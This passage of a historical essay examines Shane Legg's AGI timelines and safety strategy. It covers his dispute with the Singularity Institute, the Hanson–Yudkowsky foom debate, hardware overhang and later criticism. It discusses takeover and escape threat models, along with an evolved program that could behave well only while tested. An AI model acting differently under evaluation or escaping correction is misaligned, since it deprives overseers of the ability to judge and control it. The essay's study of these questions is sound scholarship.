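Even a modest allowance for error lowers the 90% considerably. Most of that probability shifts to later years, because most people who disagreed with Legg expected AGI to take longer.

A poll soon confirmed that Legg's estimate was unusual. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2011) reports the answers that participants at a machine intelligence conference gave in January 2011 to almost the same question Legg answered in his interview. About 41% of those present replied, 35 people in all. AI Impacts, a project that collects forecasts about AI, gives their median year for a 50% chance as 2050, the year by which Legg saw a 90% chance. An earlier survey polled a less specialised group, 26 of the contributors to a volume on converging technologies supported by the US National Science Foundation. Their median estimate for AI functionally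 equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

Such polls can't show that Legg was wrong, because they are small and informal and miss some people who shared his estimate but had a reason to keep quiet about it. Legg wrote in the comments that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and did not mention AGI in their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks. But Shulman had asked about confidence, and Legg's answers in the 2011 interview read almost like a concession on that point. They put only about 60% of the probability in the years from 2018 to 2036. Legg did not say that he had changed his mind, and at the end of the year he published the narrower distribution again.

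## What Legg thought the danger was and what he wanted done about it

In the 2011 interview in which he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He ranked an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens.

When the interviewer asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction, Legg said it depended on the period. He thought people would probably die out sooner or later, with technology likely playing a part, but that this could take a million years. For extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because nobody would deliberately design a machine to cause it and a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do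 so efficiently.

Legg's "5% to 50%" answered a question that assumed the AI was badly done, so it is not his overall probability of catastrophe. In the same interview he gave a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2050. If all such AI were badly done, the two answers would imply a 4.5% to 45% chance of extinction by about 2051. If only half were, the range would be about 2% to 23%. Few researchers took this risk seriously, although even a 2% chance of extinction is high.

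Legg's early date affects the urgency of the problem more than its size. Someone who expected AGI in 2085, the median answer in the survey of technology contributors, could accept the same range and still rank AI among the century's worst risks, but would expect almost sixty more years to prepare. Most of Legg's disagreement with the Singularity Institute was about what to do if there wasn't much time.

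### From human level to superhuman

In his thesis, Legg had explained why he didn't expect machines to stop at the human level. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, which suits an animal that has to carry it around. A large supercomputer of the time used 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much, and a few billion dollars would have bought a much larger one. The wires on a 2008 microchip were also 20 times thinner than the fibres that carry signals between neurons, and they carried signals 4 million times faster. Legg allowed that a nerve impulse and an electrical pulse might not be directly comparable, but he found it hard to believe that nobody could improve on nerve fibres by at least a few orders of magnitude. Machines could also copy knowledge from one another instead of each learning it separately.

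None of this makes such a machine hostile. An agent in Hutter's framework can't choose its ultimate goal, which is always to collect reward. Legg thought this was probably good, since people would want to define a machine's main objective themselves. But they would have to define it well, and he didn't expect the machine's intelligence to solve that problem for them. In one of his replies to Yudkowsky, collected on the forum page *Shane Legg*, he argued that a superintelligent machine would come to understand human morality, because it couldn't predict people's behaviour otherwise. But he added that this understanding would be just as useful to a machine trying to eliminate people as to one trying to deliver them into paradise.

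Legg's London talk of 31 October 2009 shows most clearly how he connected the hardware trend to the danger. In the scenario on his last slide, as Wood reports it, research groups in the early 2020s move almost human-level programs from their desktops to exaFLOPS supercomputers, which are a thousand times faster. The groups immediately gain a speed increase that would normally take fifteen years, with computing speed doubling every eighteen months. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. Legg observed that the people working on Friendly AI did not expect to have made significant progress by then, so there would be no practical theory of how to make the machine safe. Wood considered shifting research from other kinds of AGI to Friendly AI, but thought this would be very hard because researchers work independently in many countries. He also considered looking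 for reasons to think that AGI would take longer, but called that reckless.

The jump in this scenario comes from people moving a program to a bigger computer. Legg said something similar in the 2011 interview when asked how likely a human-level AI was to make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. He gave no probabilities, but he suspected that the people who understood the system would first scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would be likely to improve itself only after that.

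He didn't know how fast it would improve after that. It "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even the best possible algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power. Brute-force planning shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions at each step and examines every sequence of actions. Looking $d$ steps ahead takes $10^d$ evaluations, so an agent that can perform a million evaluations can look six steps ahead. On a machine a thousand times faster, it can look nine steps ahead. Real planners do much better than this because they skip most of the hopeless sequences, and nobody knew whether intelligence in general was closer to brute-force search or to these planners. The Halloween scenario therefore assumes that a thousand times more computing power would make a near-human program vastly more intelligent, which Legg was not prepared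 to defend two years later. He presented the scenario in 2009 as one vision of the early 2020s, and it is best read as a possibility he thought worth preparing for.

In 2011, Legg thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he called raising it a possible "double edged sword", because by the time mainstream researchers became concerned, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but warned that money alone would not help much and could make things worse. He considered the main obstacle cultural. Few people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes, and he expected the study of its risks to remain on the fringe until they did.

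### The Institute's case for safety first

The Institute argued for settling safety in advance mainly because it worried that a self-improving AI would escape control before anyone could correct its goals. In the Institute paper *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm add that even developers who set the goals in time would struggle to specify what people want.

This argument shows that the goals have to be right before the AI becomes too powerful to correct, but not that the work has to start before anyone has a design. For that, the Institute also had to claim that most ways of building an AGI give its builders no way to put the right goals in. Yudkowsky gives an example in his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he recalls persuading a would-be AGI builder that finding the right fitness metric could not make an evolutionary algorithm safe. Such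 an algorithm generates many candidate programs, scores each one with the fitness metric, keeps the best, varies them at random and repeats. The score measures how a program behaves during the tests, so a program with its makers' goals gets the same score as one that has other goals but behaves well while being tested. A team that reaches AGI this way can't fix the problem at the end by adjusting the metric, and has to start again with a different method.

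Yudkowsky told Legg that Friendly AI problems were AGI problems with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable. On this view, a safety researcher is choosing among AGI designs from the first day, and a team that ignores safety will probably choose an unstable one.

He was also pessimistic about helping other people's projects at a late stage. In a 2013 discussion with Institute staff, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy*, he said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later, when it was about to destroy the world, and showing it results that would make its AI safe. The safe project didn't have to be the Institute's own, but it had to build safety in from the ground up. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump in ability, which made this more pressing because it would leave little time for corrections. *From Turing’s Speculations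 to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes his early view that the first self-modifying AI beyond human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

In 2010, Ben Goertzel publicly rejected the idea that a proof of safety had to come first. He had employed Legg at Webmind and had later been the Institute's director of research.

### Legg's alternative

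Legg set out his own plan in a 2009 blog post called "Funding safe AGI". His impression from the outside was that the Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any chance of producing safe AGI. He thought that relying on a single, highly constrained project "spells almost certain failure".

He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital company:

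- It would back several promising teams, drop those that failed to make progress, and replace them with teams that had new ideas.
- It would develop general ideas about AGI safety in the background.
- When one team began to make serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

Legg explained his reasoning in his replies to Yudkowsky. He understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving Friendly AI very robustly and only then building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky because anyone who tried to solve the problem without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and because the solution would probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would get there first. The Institute was one small group among many, and it was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg wrote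 that if it wasn't first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. His own aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was probably the one that would matter.

This argument depends heavily on when Legg expected AGI. If it was sixty years away, a small group might well work out a theory of safety before anyone needed it. But Legg thought AGI was likely in the 2020s, and the theory had barely been started, so he saw little chance of a small group finishing it in time.

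The obvious drawback of his plan is that paying several teams to build AGI probably brings it closer and increases the number of people who know how to build it. A later reader of the post compared the reasoning to the case for gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how to stop them. Dropping the teams that make slow progress also puts pressure on all of them to hurry, and a team that stops to check its design is likely to look slow. Legg could have answered that other people would build AGI anyway, and that a funder at least has some influence over the teams it funds. That argument works only if one of the funded teams wins. Legg didn't set up such a fund, and the following year he co-founded DeepMind, which was a single team.

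### The chicken and the egg

The 2011 interviewer asked whether it was important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, and asked how anyone could make something safe without properly understanding it. He thought people could usefully address some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

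A reader of the interview replied that researchers could work towards a concrete understanding of AGI without trying to build it. They could understand a space of possible designs, verify that it is safe, and only then explore within it.

This is a good reply, and Legg's thesis supports it. He had spent years proving results about AIXI, which nobody can build, and he noted in the thesis that such theory let people study the properties of intelligent machines before any existed. But the reply assumes that researchers can tell in advance which space of designs contains one that works. In 2011 the candidates included logical reasoning systems, evolutionary algorithms, scaled-down versions of AIXI and networks modelled on the brain. Verifying one of these would have helped little if another produced the first AGI.

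Another result in the thesis gives some reason to doubt that proof will achieve much. Legg showed that any program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex itself. He then showed that, past a certain level, no fixed system of mathematical proof can identify such a program, even though such programs exist. If the system could prove that a particular program had this ability, a search through all possible proofs would find the program, and that search would be a short description of it. But the program is too complex to have a short description, so no such proof can exist.

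Legg concluded that this significantly limits people's ability to design and analyse powerful AI algorithms. The theorem is about proving that a program predicts well, not that it is safe, and it covers extremely general programs that nobody may need. It doesn't rule out a provably safe AGI, but it suggests that insisting on proof could exclude some of the most powerful designs, which would put a careful team at a disadvantage against a careless one.

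### How much could late safety work achieve?

A commenter called Vladimir, arguing the Institute's side, told Legg that beating other projects to AGI matters only if you can provide a better outcome than they would. Legg replied that doing better "might not be all that hard", because most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was nuts, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because its builders hadn't considered safety at all.

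A rough calculation makes it easier to see what they disagreed about. Let $D$ be the chance that the first AGI causes a catastrophe if its builders ignore safety. If the Institute has a chance $f$ of finishing first with a design that is completely safe, its plan lowers the risk by $f \times D$. Legg's plan lowers it by $g \times r$, where $g$ is the chance that the leading team accepts help and $r$ is how much late safety work reduces the danger from that team's design. Neither side gave numbers, so these are invented. With $D$ at 95% and $f$ at 2%, the Institute's plan removes about 2 percentage points of risk. If $g$ is 30% and $r$ is 10 points, Legg's plan removes 3. If $r$ is only 5 points, it removes 1.5 and the Institute's plan is better. (The sum leaves out any harm from funding more teams.)

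Legg was confident that $f$ was tiny, partly because of his forecast. Yudkowsky thought $r$ was close to zero, because a design chosen without regard to safety would usually be impossible to fix. Each had a fairly good argument for his own point but much less to say about the other's. Most researchers ignored safety, so there was room for improvement, but the achievable improvements may still have been too small to matter.

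Another of Legg's exchanges with Yudkowsky shows how hard it was to be sure of even a modest improvement. Legg defended a machine that only makes predictions, using an advanced form of context tree weighting with enormous amounts of data and hardware. Context tree weighting predicts the next symbol in a sequence by combining what has followed recent stretches of different lengths. Legg conceded that a predictor free to run arbitrary code could be a problem, but said this one would be much simpler. Vladimir then suggested that such a system might come to treat the outside world as part of its own computation, which Legg found intuitively plausible. He wrote that the line between a harmless predictor and a machine that uses its surroundings as a resource might be "very thin", which would be "really bad news".

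If people scale up the first human-level system themselves, as Legg expected, there is a period when they understand the system and can still change it, so $r$ could be substantial. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected something similar. He told Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that in any field a team of people and computers would probably surpass human ability before a computer alone did (GiveWell 2011). He thought this applied to the study of intelligence itself, so there was a good chance that new tools would make the Institute's early work moot before AGI arrived. But those tools would help people build AGI as well as make it safe, and he gave no reason to think they would help more with safety.

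### Legg's later position

Legg still favors fitting safety work to the systems people are building. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan safety measures on the assumption that AGI will come from current machine learning methods. They also assume, as Legg did in his thesis, that AI will not stop at human ability. Because they are uncertain when AGI will arrive, they want measures that developers can put in place quickly.

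They depart from the Halloween scenario in expecting no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. That would give developers time to test each system before building a much stronger one. They propose two defences against an AI with the wrong goals. Developers should train it to have the right ones, using other AI systems to help people judge its work, and should also monitor it and restrict its access to limit the harm if the training fails. Before deploying a system, they would make a "safety case", a structured argument that it is safe enough, which is a weaker standard than the proof Yudkowsky had hoped for.

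## The view that new insights, not computing power, would bring AGI

Legg's plan for AI safety depended on his predicted dates for AGI. Many people around the Singularity Institute did not think anyone could predict such dates, because they expected AGI to require a new insight. On his website, Yudkowsky says that the kind of singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", though his own early forecasts relied more on hardware than this suggests.

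### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* as a teenager in 1996. It contains a hardware forecast, which the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, quoted on a mailing list. At the existing rate of progress, Yudkowsky wrote, computers would match the human brain around 2035. They would then take over the work of designing computers. Their first doubling of computer speed would take two years. Thinking twice as fast, they would manage the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

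$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

so computing power would go to infinity in about 2039. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* gives the essay's result as 2021, citing version 1.2.5, so Yudkowsky seems to have changed the inputs between versions.

Hanson doubted that hardware progress depended so simply on how much thinking went into it. He didn't expect computers to improve twice as fast if twice as many people designed them next year. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, answered that the passage was only meant to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified an endless eighteen-month doubling time. Three years later, another reader calculated from the essay that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, replied that it was "a metaphor, not a projection".

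In 1998 he made a bolder claim of his own. He thought he could build a superhuman AI within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. With much less computing power, he thought it might take ten years, using a substantial part of the internet of the time. He believed no field except his own needed to advance, and wrote that humanity had "passed the point of no return in 1996". This was already the insight-driven view, although his plan assumed an enormous budget.

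In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough, and wanted to spread the work across open-source programmers and a new AI industry. His target was 2010, or preferably 2005. He described this as a deadline rather than the most likely date, because he feared that people would first use nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) to destroy humanity. By April 2001, however, he had added a note saying that a private research team might manage with fewer resources, thanks to a better understanding of how to design a self-improving AI.

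In the same year he and his colleagues at the Institute expected their AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel quotes this as a failed prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The original passage added that the estimate was only a guess and depended heavily on funding.

In a January message, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why the date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. The main reason, he said, was that he had figured out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power AGI needs by "three or four orders of magnitude", because neurons are slow. They fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to react within half a second can take only about a hundred steps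 in a row. Yudkowsky thought the brain used most of its parallel power to squeeze into one step what a fast chip could do as a sequence of operations. He pointed out that even a spreadsheet would need massive parallel power on a 200-hertz processor.

The next day, Yudkowsky mentioned his old estimate of $10^{17}$ operations per second, available in 2025. The cut lowers it to between $10^{13}$ and $10^{14}$, the range Moravec had estimated from the retina. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold smaller requirement brings the date forward by fifteen years, to 2010, and a ten-thousandfold smaller one by twenty, to 2005. Yudkowsky didn't do this calculation in either message, and he listed other reasons, such as unexpectedly fast progress in nanotechnology. The match may be partly luck. But he could have reached his date from the hardware trend alone, and in 2001 his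 method wasn't far from Legg's. The larger difference was that Legg allowed years for people to find the algorithms, while Yudkowsky thought he more or less had them.

Another member of the list, Samantha Atkins, asked where she could find the design, the funding plan and some peer-reviewed evidence for the claim about neurons. Yudkowsky said that he had claimed to know how to do it, not to have written it down, and that he wasn't making a career out of the argument about neurons. The Institute still had to get tax-exempt status, turn his ideas into a detailed design, raise money and hire engineers. It also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, for the project. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky still seems to have thought in 2005 that a very small team could build AGI from a deeper version of his theory. None of this produced a working AI.

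### A brain in a box in a basement

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind. The Institute later published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book also contains a transcript of a debate that they held in person in 2011, and the best-known description of the insight-driven view comes from there. (Garfinkel assigns it to 2008, but the page number he gives falls within the 2011 transcript.)

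Yudkowsky said that he and people who thought like him tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a team much like the AGI projects of the day finds some deep new insights and combines them with what other scientists have published. After working in its basement for a while, the team creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. The team doesn't need a large organisation or a large computer to do this.

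Garfinkel picks out four reasons that Yudkowsky gave for thinking this possible. One is the size of the human genome. It has about three billion letters, each of which takes two bits because there are four possible letters, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like $10^{14}$ synapses, too many for the genome to list one by one, so the genome has to contain a much shorter set of rules from which a brain can grow and learn. If the design for a human mind fits into less than a gigabyte, a few people might be able to write a design for a mind.

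Garfinkel finds it quite plausible that about ten million lines of code would be enough to train a system that can do whatever a given person can. But he points out that such a system might still need so much computing power that hardware would be the main obstacle. He is right, because a program's length is a poor guide to how long it has to run. AIXI is an extreme case, since it can be defined in a few lines but no computer can run it. The genome argument supports the claim that the missing knowledge is compact, but it doesn't show how much computing power is needed to use that knowledge.

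Yudkowsky also argued that, judging by the principles neuroscientists and cognitive scientists had worked out, the brain didn't look very complicated compared with something like a computer operating system. Legg had a similar impression after his year among neuroscientists, though neither could know how many principles were still missing.

Chimpanzees have mostly the same brain architecture as people, but people are better at every branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small improvement in architecture can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do, so an AI project might also go from useless to superhuman after a small change. But a human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and at Legg's rate of progress, computers become three times as powerful in less than two and a half years. Someone who thinks computing power matters most can therefore attribute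 the difference to a modest increase in hardware. The comparison can't settle the question because size and architecture both changed, and their effects can't be separated.

His remaining reason was that natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind, so the designer doesn't have to be a genius. But evolution had billions of years and an immense number of organisms to work with, so its success is at least as good an argument for computing power. It supports the case for a small team only if human researchers can find by understanding what evolution found by trial and error. That assumption is the point in dispute, though it may well be true, since engineers built aeroplanes without having to evolve them.

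The history of AI offered better evidence. Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, reviewed it for a talk in October 2010, and *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises their findings. Faster hardware had brought some impressive improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, but in many areas the link between hardware and performance was weak, and better software often brought larger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI depended on rare inventions that have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand people can do in ten years, because some experiments can't begin until others have finished.

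This is probably the strongest argument for the insight-driven view, but people like Moravec had an answer to it. He estimated that the machines that had held robotics researchers back for decades were at least ten million times too slow. If human-level performance needs close to a brain's computing power, then even a billionfold improvement would leave researchers with disappointing machines for many years, as long as the computers they could afford started far below that level and stayed below it. The record up to 2010 therefore fits both views.

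### Hanson's reply

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers design tools that help them design better tools. They keep the improvements to themselves and plan to emerge only when they are productive enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

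Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart understood that computers could help people improve computers, and he saw in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. The team had the right insights decades early and was using its own tools to build better ones. Yet it didn't become radically productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled through time to see a modern computer. He wrote that useful tools need not only a few big insights but also "thousands of small insights" that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

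He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. One is "lumpy design", meaning that competitors differ more when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Leaked information narrows the gap, because rivals can copy the leader. Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better mouse makes an engineer slightly faster without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own code is improving the system that makes the improvements.

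Yudkowsky's addition explains why progress might be fast once an AI can do AI research well, but not how a small team gets that far. Hanson's question about lumpiness still applies to that earlier stage. If building the first capable AI takes thousands of small insights, a small team will have to wait for others to find most of them, and its rivals will learn about them from the same papers.

Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", Hanson's term for the accumulated knowledge that a mind works with. He thought a clever architecture wouldn't be much use without a lot of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that giving a chimpanzee more knowledge does not produce a scientist. That is a good reply to the claim that content is sufficient, but Hanson only needed content to be necessary and hard to acquire, and a person raised without language or teaching wouldn't produce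 much science either.

### Why the view gives no date

Forecasters can extrapolate hardware trends because many companies make small improvements every year, but they have no similar trend to extrapolate for insights. Solomonoff, whose work on prediction Hutter had built on, openly acknowledged this uncertainty in 1985. According to AI Impacts, he allowed between one and fifty years for a general theory of intelligence, then ten or fifteen more for a machine that could solve problems about as well as people in some technical professions. That puts the machine between 1996 and 2050.

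The simplest way to model such a wait is to suppose that each year brings the same small chance of success. If the chance is 3%, the probability of success within ten years is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%,$$

and the median wait is about 23 years. If ten years pass without success, the median wait is still 23 years. Nobody gets any warning, because the year before the discovery looks like every other year.

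In practice nobody knows the yearly chance either. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), whose work is listed by AI Impacts, tried to deal with this by using a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail. In its simplest form, if people have already waited $T$ years, the probability that the total wait will exceed $t$ years is $T/t$. The field of AI was about 60 years old in 2013, so the total wait had a 50% chance of exceeding 120 years, which puts the median 60 years away. The same formula gives a 10% chance of success within seven years and a 10% chance that the wait lasts more than another 540 years. Fallenstein and Mennen were estimating the time until a clear sign that human-level AI was imminent, and their median was also about 60 years. Legg's forecasts gave a much narrower range of dates.

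Such a wide range did not reassure Yudkowsky and his colleagues, because not knowing when something will happen is no reason to think it will happen late. *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post about arguments that Tallinn was making, compares the missing discovery with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had failed to prove the theorem for over three hundred years before Wiles succeeded, after working on it for years largely in secret. Someone judging progress by the number of failed attempts would have had no reason to expect the proof in the 1990s.

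People who predicted that an insight would bring AGI soon usually thought they already had the insight or could see a shortcut. Yudkowsky made such a prediction in 2001. In 2007 the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years, and probably less than five, because he thought other researchers were taking unnecessarily difficult routes. Both men were wrong, which counts against their particular ideas. But their failures fit the view that such insights are hard to predict, since even the people working on them could not tell how close they were.

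### Hardware overhang

Another reason Tallinn worried about a late discovery was that computers keep getting faster while researchers look for the algorithm. By the time somebody finds it, the world may have far more computing power than AGI needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) notes that if people can switch this hardware to running AI, many powerful systems will probably exist as soon as one does.

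Shulman and Sandberg (2010) begin *Implications of a software-limited singularity* with an argument, which they attribute to Moravec, Solomonoff and others, that cheap hardware will exceed the power of the brain within a few decades. According to this argument, somebody will then probably develop the software within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg notes that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. He and Shulman asked what would follow if the critics were right and software was the bottleneck.

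Suppose that $t_0$ is the first year in which a leading project can afford enough hardware to run one human-level AI, and that computing power for a given price doubles every eighteen months. If the algorithm arrives in year $t$, the project can run about

$$2^{(t - t_0)/1.5}$$

copies. If the algorithm is ready in year $t_0$, the project can run a single copy on its best machine. It can't have a hundred until hardware improves a hundredfold, which takes ten years, so the intelligence explosion can at first go no faster than the growth of hardware. If the algorithm comes ten years late, the project can run a hundred copies on the first day, and if it comes twenty years late it can run ten thousand. It could also use the spare power to run fewer copies faster, or to build larger ones. All of them could start working on AI research at once.

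An optimist about software should therefore expect AGI to arrive early and bring fairly gradual change, while a pessimist should expect it to arrive late and very suddenly. Sandberg writes that it looks hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. Sceptics who say that hardware is plentiful but understanding is centuries away are thus predicting the most dangerous kind of arrival. After many years of disappointment, few people would be preparing for AGI, and whoever got there first would have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety.

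Sandberg didn't find a very good remedy. Governments could set up institutions to guard against a late breakthrough, but they would have little reason to maintain them if one seemed unlikely. They could also slow Moore's law, but he doubted anybody would want that. Researchers could instead try to copy a human brain into a computer, which might depend more on hardware and scanning than on insight. But if the neuroscience took too long, an overhang would build up there too.

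Legg's forecast doesn't fit neatly into either view. On his graph, the fastest computer would be roughly a thousand times faster than a brain by 2025. He and the Institute disagreed about whether anyone could predict when AGI would arrive, but by his numbers it would arrive with a large overhang of computing power. The sudden jump in his Halloween scenario depends on such an overhang.

The overhang formula assumes that the new algorithm is about as efficient as the brain. If it is ten thousand times less efficient, it uses up twenty years of surplus hardware just to run once, although the overhang can return quickly if researchers then make the algorithm more efficient. The argument also assumes that the last insight is a large one. If the understanding comes in thousands of pieces, as Hanson expected, developers will use spare hardware as each piece arrives, leaving less of it at the end.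 The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the premise that people might be one leap of software insight from an intelligence explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* reports his objection that this claim only restates the hypothesis it is supposed to support.

An early AGI may also bring a less gradual transition than Shulman and Sandberg suggested. They assumed that a project at the limit of its budget would have nothing left for extra copies. But a system that learns can need far more computing to train than to run. Suppose a project trains an AI with $10^{26}$ FLOP over $10^7$ seconds, or about four months, so its computers run at $10^{19}$ FLOPS. If one copy of the finished AI needs $10^{15}$ FLOPS, the same computers can run ten thousand copies as soon as training ends. Learning systems bring this surplus of computing whenever they arrive,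 which weakens the link between an early arrival and a gradual transition.

### Differences within the Institute's circle

Not everyone at the Institute dismissed hardware. Shulman had asked Legg for a wider range of dates, but he treated computing power as affecting both the search for AGI and what happens afterwards. In the 2008 debate he contributed two posts on brain emulation, the route to AGI for which hardware trends are most informative.

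The Institute also built *The Uncertain Future*, a web-based forecasting model. Visitors entered probabilities for questions such as how much computing power AI would need and how long hardware would keep improving, and the program combined the answers into a distribution of dates. Hardware was one uncertain input among several, so visitors could enter numbers that reflected either Legg's view or Yudkowsky's.

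Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, took a cautious position. In their overview of the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) say that they won't assume that Moore's law continues or that hardware determines progress in software. The following year he surveyed forecasting methods in *When Will AI Be Created?*. According to AI Impacts, he remained uncertain because surveys of experts are unreliable, hardware is not enough without software, and progress in software may come in jumps. His view that hardware trends don't settle the date is compatible with everything Yudkowsky said about insight, but it doesn't imply that a small team in a basement is likely to win.

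Even Yudkowsky allowed that hardware might substitute for some insight. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that if nanotechnology came first and made computers vastly more powerful, a "brute-force" AI might make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities. He gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of moves. He left open whether brute force could reach human intelligence, but he thought human evolution made it worth trying. Legg was more confident in the same idea, that faster machines let people use less efficient algorithms.

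### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

Garfinkel's 2022 essay is about how far people should trust Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk from AI, which by then were close to certain doom. He lists predictions he considers dramatic and overconfident. Two have clearly failed: that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction, and that the Institute's team might well build AGI around the same time. He treats the basement scenario as unresolved but much less likely than it once seemed, because progress since the debate had required huge amounts of computing and data, as Hanson's side of the argument would suggest. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's picture came from the AI of its day, when people improved a system by writing code rather than by training it.

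Garfinkel also objects to the size of the jump. Hanson had asked in the debate about an economy that grew by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, improve by two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology, and improve further after that. Garfinkel grants that twenty orders of magnitude was not Yudkowsky's considered estimate, but says that even ten would need much stronger arguments than those based on the size of the genome and the gap between people and chimpanzees.

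Garfinkel warns that he cherry-picked predictions that looked bad, and says that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression. He gave about a 50% chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in the essay. He also notes that Hanson made a bad misjudgement in praising Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was about twenty when he made the failed predictions, and that he has publicly disowned everything he wrote up to 2001. Others replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from his record, and asked what he had learned from the dates he had predicted early on. In the comments, AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people with a clean record have never made a large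 claim. He thought readers should correct for the overconfidence and still take the ideas very seriously. Garfinkel said he was asking whether people should rely on Yudkowsky's probabilities, and didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative.

Garfinkel is right on that narrower question, which is the one that matters for predicting dates. An original thinker can be the first to see a danger and still predict its timing poorly.

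Yudkowsky has said that later events made his side of the debate look better than Hanson's, and that people who accepted Hanson's arguments were unprepared for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and for the language model GPT-3. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress, disputed this. He said that GPT-3 was closer to what he had expected than to Yudkowsky's view, and that it was hard to tell who had been surprised because Yudkowsky rarely made testable predictions.

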